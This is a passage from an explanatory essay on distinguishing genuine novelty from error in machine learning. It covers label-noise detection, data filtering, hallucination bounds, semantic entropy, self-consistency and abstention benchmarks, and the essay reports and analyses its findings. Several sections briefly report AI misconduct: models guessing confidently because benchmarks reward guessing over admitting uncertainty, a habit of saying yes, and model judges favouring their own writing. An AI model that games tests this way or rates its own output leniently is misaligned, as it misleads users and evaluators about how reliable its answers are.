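| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.9% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.4% |

Across all ten datasets, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong, and the true rate is probably higher because the workers checked only flagged items. But about half the flagged items were labelled correctly, including a view of a runway from an airplane's cockpit, labelled as an airplane, and a close-up of part of an antique sewing machine.

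Such errors are expected because confident learning assumes that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true category. Under that assumption, people are equally likely to mislabel an unusual tiger and an ordinary one, which conflicts with Feldman's observation about atypical examples. Repeated mistakes are even harder to detect, because neighbouring examples then have the same wrong label. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger networks reproduced systematic label errors more closely than smaller ones.

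Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues (2022), in *Metadata Archaeology*, instead gave the method samples of each kind of picture. They put together sets of 250 pictures, including typical ones, atypical ones, pictures with added noise and pictures with random labels. They trained a network on these along with the rest of the training data and recorded how its loss on each picture changed over time. They classified each new picture using the 20 sample pictures with the most similar loss curves. This was right about 82% of the time for the four kinds that were easiest to separate, and about 78% when they added two that were harder to tell apart.

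These numbers slightly overstate how well the method works. The researchers chose the atypical pictures by how badly other networks predicted their labels, so that set may itself include mislabelled pictures. When they searched ImageNet for pictures that behaved like those with random labels, they found wrong labels, but also artistic pictures and scenes that several labels would fit.

A more recent method also flags unusual examples along with mistakes. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) measures how training on deliberately mislabelled pictures changes a model's parameters, then subtracts more and more of that change from a model trained on ordinary data. It flags the training pictures whose predicted labels flip first as possible mistakes. In each of two standard collections, many of the first 64 pictures flagged looked mislabelled or ambiguous, and the rest were atypical or had few similar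 examples.

All these methods use more than positive examples. They need category labels, and because each picture has only one right label, every "cat" label is also evidence against "dog". *Dataset Cartography*, *Metadata Archaeology* and *Subtract the Corruption* also use deliberate errors. Forgetting times and confident learning need known errors only to check their scores.

Without labels, there is less information for telling rare correct examples from mistakes. Yousef and colleagues report that contrastive training does more harm by spreading out features when some of the supposedly normal training pictures are anomalies. They add a step that rescales the features during training, which keeps the normal pictures closer together. This helps if most of the data is sound and the anomalies are unlike it, but a rare valid picture is also unlike most of the data.

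In text, the next word serves as a kind of label. When a common phrase is misprinted, thousands of correct copies contradict the misprint. But if an obscure person's birthday appears only once in a corpus, and is wrong, there may be nothing to contradict it.

### Generating from contaminated examples

A learner that only has to produce new valid items, as in generation in the limit, can tolerate some mistakes in its examples. In the clean version of the game, it can discard any candidate set that lacks an example it has seen. With contaminated data, one bad example would eliminate the right candidate for good. Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, give each candidate a weight and reduce it after a conflict instead of discarding the candidate. With *N* candidates and *M* bad examples, the generator makes at most

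$$2\,(M + \log_2 N)$$

mistakes in total. With 1,024 candidates and 5 bad examples, that is 30, however long the game lasts.

The generator can meet the bound without identifying the bad examples, because the bound holds for every candidate at once, with *M* counting the examples that fall outside that candidate. If an odd example is valid under one candidate and a mistake under another, the guarantee for the second allows two more errors, and the generator may never determine which candidate was right. It can also avoid having to distinguish them by producing only safe items, since the guarantee doesn't require it to cover the unusual ones.

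If 1% of the examples are bad forever, the guarantee is weaker. The generator can keep its long-run error rate to about 1%, but the bound doesn't ensure that it will ever stop making mistakes. Kleinberg and colleagues also describe a 2025 result by Mehrotra and colleagues for the case where the share of bad examples shrinks towards zero. In that case, a generator can eventually stop making mistakes for any list of candidates, even if there are infinitely many bad examples.

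### Filters for training text

Developers who clean a language model's training text have to judge whether rare text is valid or a mistake, because they must keep or discard each document. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) examined the results of such filtering in C4, a collection of web pages that Google built to train language models. One filter dropped every page containing any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. It removed about 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only about 6% of those in White American English.

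Other filters learn from examples what good text looks like. For GPT-3, OpenAI used a classifier trained to tell reference text, such as Wikipedia and books, from ordinary web pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt this classifier for *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) and applied it to articles from American high-school newspapers. Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas tended to score higher. The scores weren't correlated with how factually reliable a news source was.

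This is expected of a classifier that compares two sources, as in noise-contrastive estimation. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of the web and 0.05% of the reference text. An optimal classifier trained on equal amounts of web and reference text would give a document in that dialect less than a 5% chance of being reference text, even if every sentence in the document were correct.

Filtering has since become more selective. DCLM, an open dataset from 2024, keeps roughly the tenth of its web pages that a classifier ranked highest. The classifier's examples of good text are mostly answers to instructions, along with popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. For FineWeb-Edu, also from 2024, a language model graded several hundred thousand pages for educational value. The developers trained a classifier on those grades and used it to discard about 92% of the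 full set of pages.

A language model can grade text on more than its resemblance to a reference collection, and training on either dataset improved scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. But educational value isn't the same as validity, because a joke, a poem or a conversation in dialect can get a low grade without containing a mistake. Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that losing a few examples does the most damage to subgroups that had only a few to begin with.

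## Do large language models recognise falsehoods and nonsense?

Even a language model trained on error-free text would produce some errors. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for base models, which have finished pretraining but haven't yet learned from human feedback. They turn a text generator into a classifier of valid and invalid text, and show that if the classifier is poor, the generator must make mistakes.

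### Turning a generator into a classifier

As before, *V* is the valid set and *p* is the training distribution, which gives errors zero probability. Let *E* be the set of errors and *p̂* the model's own distribution over strings. The classifier takes an exam that Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Half the exam items come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from *E*. The classifier accepts a string if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and rejects it otherwise. If err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv is the share of exam items that the classifier gets wrong, then

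$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta, \qquad \delta = \big|\,\hat p(A) - p(A)\,\big|$$

Here *A* is the set of strings that the classifier accepts, and δ measures how far the total probability the model gives them is from their true total probability. The proof counts the classifier's mistakes in two parts.

1. Suppose the classifier accepts *k* of the errors. Errors make up half the exam, so this adds *k*/(2|*E*|) to err_iiv. But the model gives each of these *k* strings a probability above 1/|*E*|, so it generates one of them with a probability of at least *k*/|*E*|, which is twice as much.
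2. Suppose the valid strings that the classifier rejects make up a share *b* of the training distribution. They add *b*/2 to err_iiv. By the definition of δ, the model puts a probability of at least *b* − δ on rejected strings. At most |*V*| of those are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, so the valid ones account for at most |*V*|/|*E*|. The rest of that probability falls on errors.

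Adding the two parts gives the bound.

An example with birthdays shows how tight the lower bound on the error rate can be. A corpus gives the birthdays of only 800 out of 1,000 people, and all 1,000 birthdays come up equally often. There are 1,000 valid claims and 364,000 errors, so the classifier's threshold is one in 364,000. A good model gives each of the 800 known claims its true probability of one in 1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it can only spread that one in 1,000 over all 365 dates, which leaves one in 365,000 per date, just under the threshold. The classifier therefore rejects every date for those 200 people, including the right one. It fails on a fifth of the valid items and on none of the errors, so err_iiv is 10%. With δ at zero, the model must generate errors at least 19.7% of the time, and its actual rate is 19.9%.

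A model could avoid these errors by repeating only the 800 claims it has seen. It would then give all its probability to claims that make up 80% of the training distribution, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would allow an error rate of zero. But it would give the other 200 valid claims zero probability, so its loss would be infinite as soon as one of them appeared in new text. A model that always answers "I don't know" also avoids errors and fits the training distribution very badly.

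Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gives the accepted strings slightly too much probability in total, scaling all of their probabilities down a little, and the others up to compensate, would lower the loss. δ equals the slope of the loss under this kind of rescaling, so a model flexible enough to make the adjustment hasn't reached a minimum until δ is zero.

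The bound is less relevant to tempting mistakes, because the exam draws its errors uniformly. A false date that thousands of people believe counts the same as any of the other 363,999 errors, so a model could pass the exam easily and still accept every popular myth. The bound is also uninformative when valid strings outnumber errors. In the earlier example with a million valid items and 100 invalid ones, |*V*|/|*E*| is 10,000, so the right-hand side is far below zero.

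Kalai and colleagues prove a separate bound for questions with exactly one right answer and few alternatives. Their example is a trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicts each word from the previous two. The model must choose between "her mind" and "his mind" to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of". Both sentences end in "out of", so the model gives "her mind" the same probability *q* in each. It errs with probability 1 − *q* on the first sentence and *q* on the second. The average is one half however much text the model has trained on, so the errors don't come from missing facts.

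### Facts seen once

Unlike in the birthday example, developers don't know how many facts their corpus is missing, but they can estimate it by counting the facts that appear exactly once, as in the Good-Turing estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) used this count to set a lower bound on hallucination for arbitrary facts, which can't be worked out from the rest of the data. The later paper derives nearly the same result from the Is-It-Valid bound and extends it to prompts and to "I don't know" answers. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts.

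The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how often the model will be asked a question whose answer never appeared there. The once-seen facts are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong, since it may have memorised them all.

In the formal version, each question has one right answer, drawn uniformly at random from the possible answers and independently of every other question. The training data consists of *N* examples, and *s* is the share of them that contain the only answer to their question. With a probability of at least 99%,

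$$\text{err} \;\ge\; s - \frac{2}{|E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where |*E_c*| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, 364 for birthdays. The third term is large unless *N* is very large. With *s* at 20% and δ at zero, a million examples guarantee an error rate of only 7.7%, while 100 million guarantee 18%. So "20% seen once means 20% hallucinated" is a good approximation for web-sized corpora and a poor one for small datasets.

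The main step in the proof is close to the two-worlds argument. Training can't depend on an answer that the data doesn't contain, so we can treat the missing answers as if they were drawn after training ends, when the model's probabilities are already fixed. Whatever those probabilities are, the classifier they imply does no better than a coin toss on the missing answers.

Kalai and colleagues also show that a simple learner can almost match this error rate. It memorises every answer it has seen, gives "I don't know" as often as that response appears in the training text, and otherwise guesses at random. For arbitrary facts, then, the lowest error rate a calibrated base model can achieve is about the share of items seen only once in training.

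Few real facts are as patternless as this. Dissertation titles, for example, resemble one another and fit their authors' fields, but these patterns still leave a huge number of candidates. When the researchers asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, all three gave a plausible title, but none gave the correct title or year.

### Harder than classifying, easier than detecting

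Kalai and colleagues say that generating valid output is harder than classifying it. In Gold's game, a learner can eventually generate valid items from any countable collection, yet for many collections no detector can determine whether a model makes errors. These results don't contradict each other because they compare different tasks.

Suppose the valid numbers are the even numbers up to 1,000, all equally common in the training data, and a generator produces only multiples of 4. It never makes a mistake, which is all that generation in the limit requires. It still fails in the Is-It-Valid setting, where δ is 0.5 because the generator gives all its probability to numbers that make up half the training distribution. Kalai and colleagues are concerned with generators that match the whole distribution, including the parts where the right answer is hard to know.

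The classifiers also see different data. The training set in the Is-It-Valid problem includes labelled errors, while the detector in Gold's game sees only valid items. Base models have no labelled errors, which would make judging easier, and their training pushes them to cover everything, which makes generating harder. For most collections, Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem rules out achieving both full validity and full breadth under these conditions.

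### Fluency and truth

A language model learns which text is likely, and a likely sentence can be false. One might therefore object that treating a sentence's probability as a judgement about its validity confuses fluency with truth.

The proof doesn't depend on making that mistake. *E* can be any set of plausible strings, and the paper's illustrations include misspelled greetings, wrong letter counts and false birthdays. All 365 claims about a person's birthday are equally fluent, and the training text contains only true ones, so nothing in this setting rewards the model for preferring a fluent falsehood to a clumsy truth. It still produces falsehoods, because it has to distribute its probability over some set of strings. The threshold classifier is only a device for counting errors, and the proof doesn't assume that a language model uses anything like it.

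The objection applies more strongly to real training data, from which a base model also learns popular myths, such as the claim that people use only a tenth of their brains. Kalai and colleagues list this as a separate cause of error, "garbage in, garbage out", but do not analyse it formally. It needs a different remedy, because although more data would fill in some of the missing birthdays, more of the same kind of data would only raise the probability a model gives to a popular myth.

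### What feedback training changes

Kalai and colleagues state that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate. In OpenAI's summary of the paper, they repeat this point and add that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone could find.

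Training on human feedback reduces some errors, especially conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, where people can supply corrections missing from the corpus. Training on new facts is less reliable. Kalai and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues in which fine-tuning on unfamiliar information first lowered the hallucination rate, then raised it.

Feedback training can also damage calibration. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) compared the model's answers to multiple-choice questions before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that score well. The average gap between the probability the model assigned to an answer and how often such answers were right was under 1 percentage point in the base model and about 7 points after reinforcement learning.

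Poorer calibration need not mean more falsehoods. By the Is-It-Valid bound, a model that errs less than its base version must have a larger δ, since it no longer reproduces the training distribution. A model that declines to answer 200 questions about birthdays is badly calibrated in this sense, but it is better than one that guesses. Users need a model's stated confidence to match how often it is right, and the GPT-4 comparison suggests that reinforcement learning made this match worse.

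Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after training because most benchmarks reward guessing. On a test that marks answers only right or wrong, a guess at an unknown birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" earns nothing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark answers this way and give no credit for abstaining. A model that guesses whenever it is unsure will therefore outrank an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. The *Nature* version of their paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Accuracy Incentivizes Hallucinations*, takes its title from this argument.

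They propose that tests announce a confidence target *t*. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model that is right with probability *c* can then expect a score of

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive exactly when *c* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 95% sure gains half a point on average by answering, and one that is 60% sure loses 3.

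The incentive clearly exists, and the arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the paper is theoretical. It doesn't compare the same model trained under both scoring rules, so it doesn't measure how much of the remaining hallucination is due to the exams. The proposal also requires the model to have a usable estimate of *c*, and a scoring rule can't create one for a claim on which the model's evidence is misleading.

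Hallucination rates have fallen a good deal. In September 2026, OpenAI published a rate of 4.2% for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that day it changed the figures to 2% and 9.4%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). The change increased the ratio between the older model's rate and the newer one's from about three to nearly five. A model's rate can drop because it knows more or because it declines more questions, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

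### Asking the same question again

When a model is guessing, its answer often changes if someone repeats the question. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave "03-07" (3 July or 7 March), 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

Semantic entropy turns this observation into a score. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, who published the method in *Nature* in 2024, sample several answers to the same question and use a language model to group those that mean the same thing, so that "30 September" and "September 30th" count as one answer. If *P*(*C*) is the share of probability in group *C*, the score is

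$$H = -\sum_{C} P(C)\,\log_2 P(C)$$

DeepSeek's three dates differ in meaning, so they form three groups and have a semantic entropy of about 1.6 bits. Three identical answers would score 0. Averaged over 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.79 for detecting wrong answers. Entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning had an AUROC of 0.69, and asking the model whether its own answer was true scored about the same. The models tested were from 2023 or earlier.

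The method can't catch an error that a model makes every time. If DeepSeek had said 15 June in all three attempts, its score would have been 0, but the answer would still have been wrong. In a milder case from the paper on hallucination, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". With only two different answers, the score can't exceed 1 bit, so by this measure the model looks more reliable here than on the date question, though all ten answers were wrong. Farquhar and colleagues claim only to detect errors that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next.

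High entropy can also be harmless. For example, "She ordered a" has many good endings. The score measures how much the model's answers vary, which is a reasonable indicator of error only when the question has a single right answer.

Other methods look for a signal in the model itself. Kalai and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which a model's internal activations, and its replies to questions about its own answers, helped predict whether it was right. Longer reasoning also helps with some errors. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled "DEEPSEEK" letter by letter and counted one D. This worked because the question contained everything needed to answer it, which is not true of a question about someone's birthday.

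### Does a model agree with itself?

Developers often have a language model check its own work. For example, a coding model may review its own changes, or a medical assistant may check whether its advice left out a warning. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) first set out to establish whether a model applies a concept the same way when it generates and when it evaluates.

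In each of 12 tests, a model had to produce something with a given property and then judge whether the result had it. In one test, the model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer, then had to answer its own question. In another, it produced an invalid example of a concept, then had to recognise it as invalid. The tests covered 491 concepts and ten models, the newest of which were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Scores are adjusted for chance, so 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect agreement.

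The ten models scored an average of 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples and 0.67 at recognising their own invalid ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 and 0.69 on these tasks, and 0.13 on the "none of the above" test, which is within the margin of error of guessing. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch, listed its attributes as the task required, and then denied that the line had all of them.

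Models may agree with themselves less on invalid examples than on valid ones because they are worse at spotting errors than at confirming what is right. They may also have a habit of saying yes, which raises agreement on valid examples and lowers it on invalid ones. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate this habit from real consistency. A model may also score low because it tried to write an invalid example, accidentally wrote a valid one, and then correctly judged it valid.

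They then compared consistency with reliability, using a collection of medical mistakes that language models had made and doctors had confirmed. They measured how often each model repeated the known mistakes for each medical concept. More consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers accounted for the models' scores on a medical exam. A 0.1 rise in consistency was associated with about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake.

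That relationship held between models but not within them. A model's consistency about a concept didn't help predict whether it would make mistakes about that concept. So the finding rests on differences among only ten models, which also differ in many other ways. It also weakened considerably when the researchers left out one test, in which a model writes a correct answer with an incomplete justification and then judges the justification. A model that approves incomplete reasoning may well also leave safety warnings out of medical advice, which was a common mistake in the collection. The evidence is too weak to conclude that more consistent models are less safe, and the safer conclusion is that a model's agreement with itself is poor evidence that it is right, for the same reason that semantic entropy misses repeated errors.

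A second model isn't a fully independent check either. Mancoridis and Hitzig cite several studies in which leading models made highly correlated mistakes, and others in which models acting as judges favoured their own writing.

### Questions without an answer

Some questions have no right answer because they leave out necessary information, rest on a false premise or ask about something nobody knows. A model that recognises nonsense should decline to answer them or point out what is wrong.

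In 2025, Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta published AbstentionBench, which combines 20 datasets of such questions, and used it to test 20 models. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Extra training in reasoning lowered the rate of correct abstention by 24% on average, and the rate fell even in mathematics and science, which such training concentrates on. A carefully written instruction to the model helped but didn't solve the problem.

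This fits Kalai and colleagues' account of exams well. Training in reasoning typically rewards a model for reaching an answer that a program can check, and a question missing a necessary number is never among the rewarded ones. The models are from 2025 or earlier, though, and the benchmark measures how a model responds to a defective question, which may differ from what it can detect. An instruction did help, which would be unlikely if the models could not tell defective questions from sound ones.

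### Judging new ideas

A research proposal is new almost by definition, and it has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can tell good proposals from bad ones in AI safety research, which studies how to prevent AI systems from doing harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported the work.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident about both scores and scored the proposals at least two points apart. The tested model must pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

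Even experts agree only moderately on such judgements. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of colleagues 53% of the time, which is about chance. Agreement was 68% among confident judgements made after discussion, and Baig and colleagues estimate it at 77% on the final pairs. For that estimate, they often had to compare scores from two different people, one for each proposal. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

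| | Agreement with the researchers' choices |
|---|---|
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% |
| Claude Fable 5, most reasoning effort | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5, least reasoning effort | 48% |
| Lowest-scoring model | about 41% |

Fable 5 was the only model to score above the range expected by chance, and it did so narrowly. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points, so the benchmark can't be used to rank the other models. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, among the best models at general tasks, scored near chance.

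Some of the failures had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. They gave this as the deciding reason 42% of the time when both proposals answered the same question and 5% of the time when the questions differed. Hiding the question raised accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs by 17 percentage points.

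On the other 74 pairs, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. If that figure and the overall 60% come from the same runs, it was right on only about four of the 18 same-question pairs, far worse than guessing. A score that low suggests a misplaced criterion, which developers may be able to correct, more than a lack of any judgement. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

A reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough to work with. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The ten-minute estimate matches the paper's schedule, which allowed 150 minutes of scoring and discussion for every 15 proposals. The more basic limitation is that nobody carried out the proposed research, so the labels record only which idea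 a researcher preferred, and a model could disagree with the researchers and be right.

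## What must be added to valid examples to tell novelty from error?

Many new items are easier to check than research proposals. A compiler can test a formula, an expert can look into a bird report, and the rules of Go determine who won.

Karbasi and colleagues proved that labelled errors help enormously in principle, but outlier exposure showed a practical weakness of errors collected in advance, which is that they help mainly against similar errors. The alternatives differ in what they supply, what they cost and where they fail:

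| Addition | Supplies | Costs | Fails on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity queries | Verdicts on the model's own outputs | One check per output | Items nobody can judge |
| Contrasting pairs | A valid item together with an error | Someone who can find the partner | Candidates that fit the same pairs |
| A verifier | Verdicts on any item, from fixed rules | Writing the rules down exactly | Anything the rules leave out |
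| Staying close to the data | A limit on harm, but no new information | Most novelty | Data that is already harmful |
| Abstention | Somebody else's knowledge | That person's time | Confident mistakes |

### Asking about the model's own outputs

Hanneke and colleagues study a learner that has random valid examples and a list of candidate models. While it learns to generate, the learner can also make validity queries, each of which checks whether one particular item is valid. It must produce errors at most a small fraction ε of the time and fit the examples nearly as well as the best candidate that never produces an error.

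One of their examples uses formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language whose compiler can answer the queries. A simple model that predicts each character from the previous few can't track whether a brace opened much earlier still needs closing. The version that fits real formulas best may therefore produce many that don't compile. A version that never nests braces and always closes them quickly fits the data worse but produces formulas that compile.

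The learner proceeds as follows:

1. Among the candidates that can't produce any known error, choose the one that fits the valid examples best.
2. Generate a batch of items from it and query each one.
3. If they are all valid, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the errors to the list of known errors and return to step 1.

These queries are more useful than random negative examples because they find errors that the model makes. Suppose there are a million possible items, and a model produces 1,000 of them equally often, 50 of which are errors. A hundred queries about its outputs will find about five errors, while a hundred items picked at random from the million have about a 0.5% chance of including any of the model's 50 errors. The queries also measure the error rate, which valid examples can't do. If 300 outputs in a row are valid, the error rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

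ELECTRA also learns from a generator's output, but it is trained to mark the last word of "The early bird catches the beetle" as a replacement, even though a validity query would classify the sentence as valid.

The procedure can take a very long time if the learner has to return one of the candidates. Suppose each candidate produces 0 half the time and one other number the rest of the time, the data consists entirely of zeros, and only one candidate's other number is valid. All the candidates fit the data equally well, and each query rules out only one of them, so with a million candidates the learner needs about half a million queries on average. A learner that may return something other than a candidate can produce 0 every time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, in general, a learner restricted to the candidates may need exponentially many queries, while an unrestricted one needs only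 polynomially many.

The unrestricted learner stops after a fixed number of rounds and picks the model from a random earlier round. It keeps only outputs that some later model could also produce, and replaces the rest with an item it knows to be valid. The guarantee covers validity and fit to the data, but not novelty. A generator that always produces 0 is also safe, even though it never produces anything new.

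Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, show that a learner needs no queries when the true distribution is on a finite list of candidates. A candidate that gives errors a share ε of its probability has only 1 − ε left for valid items, so its average loss is at least about ε higher than that of the true distribution. With enough valid examples, choosing the best-fitting candidate is therefore enough, and the number of examples needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε. But assuming a finite list that contains the true distribution is a strong inductive bias. Rittler and Chaudhuri also show that fewer queries are needed when the valid set has a simple shape. If it belongs to a class of VC dimension *D*, roughly *D*/ε queries are often enough.

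Every query needs someone or something that can answer it. Hanneke and colleagues quote Wikipedia-style text, generated by a neural network, with links to pages called "Vatican Oriolean Diet" and "Style Mark Romanians". They couldn't tell whether such pages existed without checking. Even after checking, someone would have to decide whether a link to a missing page counts as an error, since Wikipedia itself has many such links.

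### Pairs that disagree

A contrasting pair consists of two similar items, only one of which is valid. It helps show how much of the invalid item would have to change to make it valid, which knowing that the item is wrong doesn't reveal. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (Mansouri, Simon and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that receive such pairs. In one version, the learner picks a point and receives its label along with the nearest point that has the opposite label.

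One such question is enough to learn a half-plane, which no number of valid examples could guarantee. The shortest path from a point to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so the partner's position determines both the boundary's location and its direction.

Finding the nearest partner requires someone who already knows exactly where the boundary is. Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples*, therefore study less precise partners. Suppose a machine runs safely up to some unknown setting between 0 and 1. The learner asks about a setting at distance *d* from the cut-off, and the partner lies on the other side of the cut-off, at most *d*² beyond it. If the cut-off lies somewhere in a range of length *r*, a question about the midpoint shrinks the range to at most

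$$y^2, \qquad \text{where } y + y^2 = \frac{r}{2}$$

The range shrinks from 1 to 0.134, then to 0.004, then to 0.000004. With labels alone, each question can only halve the range, so the same precision takes 18 questions instead of three. The range shrinks faster with partners because the learner knows the rule for choosing them. Without knowing that rule, the learner can tell from a partner only that the cut-off lies between the two settings.

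*Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes even more information. The learner plays Gold's game with pairs of items, without being told which item in each pair is valid. Every valid item must appear in some pair.

Suppose every whole number is valid except 3. Every correct pair then contains 3, so the pairs {3, 7} and {3, 12} are enough to identify the exception. A single correct pair also proves that an exception exists, which no number of valid examples could do.

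Pairs can also protect against mistakes in the data. If a stream of valid examples may contain one mistake, the stream could include every whole number whatever the exception is, so no learner could find the exception. With pairs, the learner can count how many pairs each number is missing from. Li and colleagues give the sequence {3, 0}, {3, 1}, {0, 4}, {3, 2}, {3, 4}, {3, 5}, in which the third pair is wrong. The number 3 is missing from only one pair, 0 and 4 are missing from four each, and 1, 2 and 5 are missing from five each. As long as there are finitely many wrong pairs, the number with the lowest count is eventually the true exception. If wrong pairs keep arriving forever, even at a rate that slows almost to nothing, no learner can reliably tell any two candidates apart.

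On clean data, though, these pairs are generally less informative than valid examples. If the valid numbers are either all the even ones or all the odd ones, a single valid example shows which. The pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and so on fit both possibilities, no matter how many are given.

### Move 37

In March 2016, the Go program AlphaGo won four of five games against the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the program had two neural networks, a policy network that chose promising moves and a value network that predicted the winner. The program first learned from thousands of games between human experts, then played against versions of itself and learned from the results.

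In the second game, AlphaGo played move 37, which a human would have had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. Google published this figure just after the match, and the professional player Fan Hui attributes it to AlphaGo's own calculations in an account on Google Arts & Culture. Demis Hassabis, who leads DeepMind, recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake, but about a hundred moves later the stone turned out to be in exactly the right place.

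A detector that flagged moves a human was unlikely to play would have flagged this one. It would also have flagged many others, because about 325 of the board's 361 points were still empty, and most moves there must have been very unlikely too. Most of those moves were presumably bad, so a move's probability alone couldn't distinguish the good one from the rest.

AlphaGo picked out move 37 by exploring possible continuations and estimating how each would end, partly with the value network and partly by quickly playing simulated games to the finish. Bailey points out in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that the move's estimated value must have been very high to outweigh the low probability that a human would choose it.

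AlphaGo got the extra information from wins and losses. By playing against itself, it could reach positions that no human game contained, and the rules of Go still determined who had won. Hassabis notes that a later version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. It started from random play and became stronger than its predecessor. A program that can generate its own examples and easily check the results may not need a collection of valid examples.

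Some of AlphaGo's other unusual moves spread to human play. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes an early attack on the corner that textbooks had long discouraged. AlphaGo left out some of the usual follow-up moves, and at least one professional soon tried its version in an official game.

The value network only estimates the result the rules will eventually determine, so it can be wrong. In the fourth game, Lee played move 78, which also had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and went on to win.

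### A proof that no corpus contained

In December 2026, Anthropic published a proof, found by one of its Claude models, that settled the invariant subspace problem after decades. The problem concerns linear operators, which turn vectors into other vectors while respecting addition and scaling. A subspace is invariant under an operator if the operator never moves a vector out of it. Take the operator that shifts an infinite sequence one place to the right and puts a zero in front:

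$$(x_1, x_2, x_3, \dots) \;\mapsto\; (0, x_1, x_2, \dots)$$

The sequences that begin with zero form an invariant subspace, because shifting one of them produces another sequence that begins with zero. Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace besides the two trivial ones, which are the zero vector alone and the whole space. (A Hilbert space is one in which vectors have lengths and angles. The problem concerns complex spaces of the "separable" kind, which are not too large to approximate with a countable set of vectors.)

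Not every operator on infinite sequences of complex numbers has a non-trivial invariant subspace. Chip.pl's *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* (2026) outlines the counterexample. The construction links larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, using operators that turn every vector into zero when applied enough times. Small adjustments then make it possible to pass to a limit. Only the infinite limit can be a counterexample, because every complex operator in finite dimensions above one has a non-trivial invariant subspace.

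Anthropic published a formal version of this argument in Lean, a language whose checker tests whether each step of a proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The checker doesn't compare the proof with others, so it can accept this argument even though no earlier text contained it. It also provides the negative feedback that was missing for the model that Hanneke and colleagues imagined, which wrote mathematics articles in the right style but without valid proofs.

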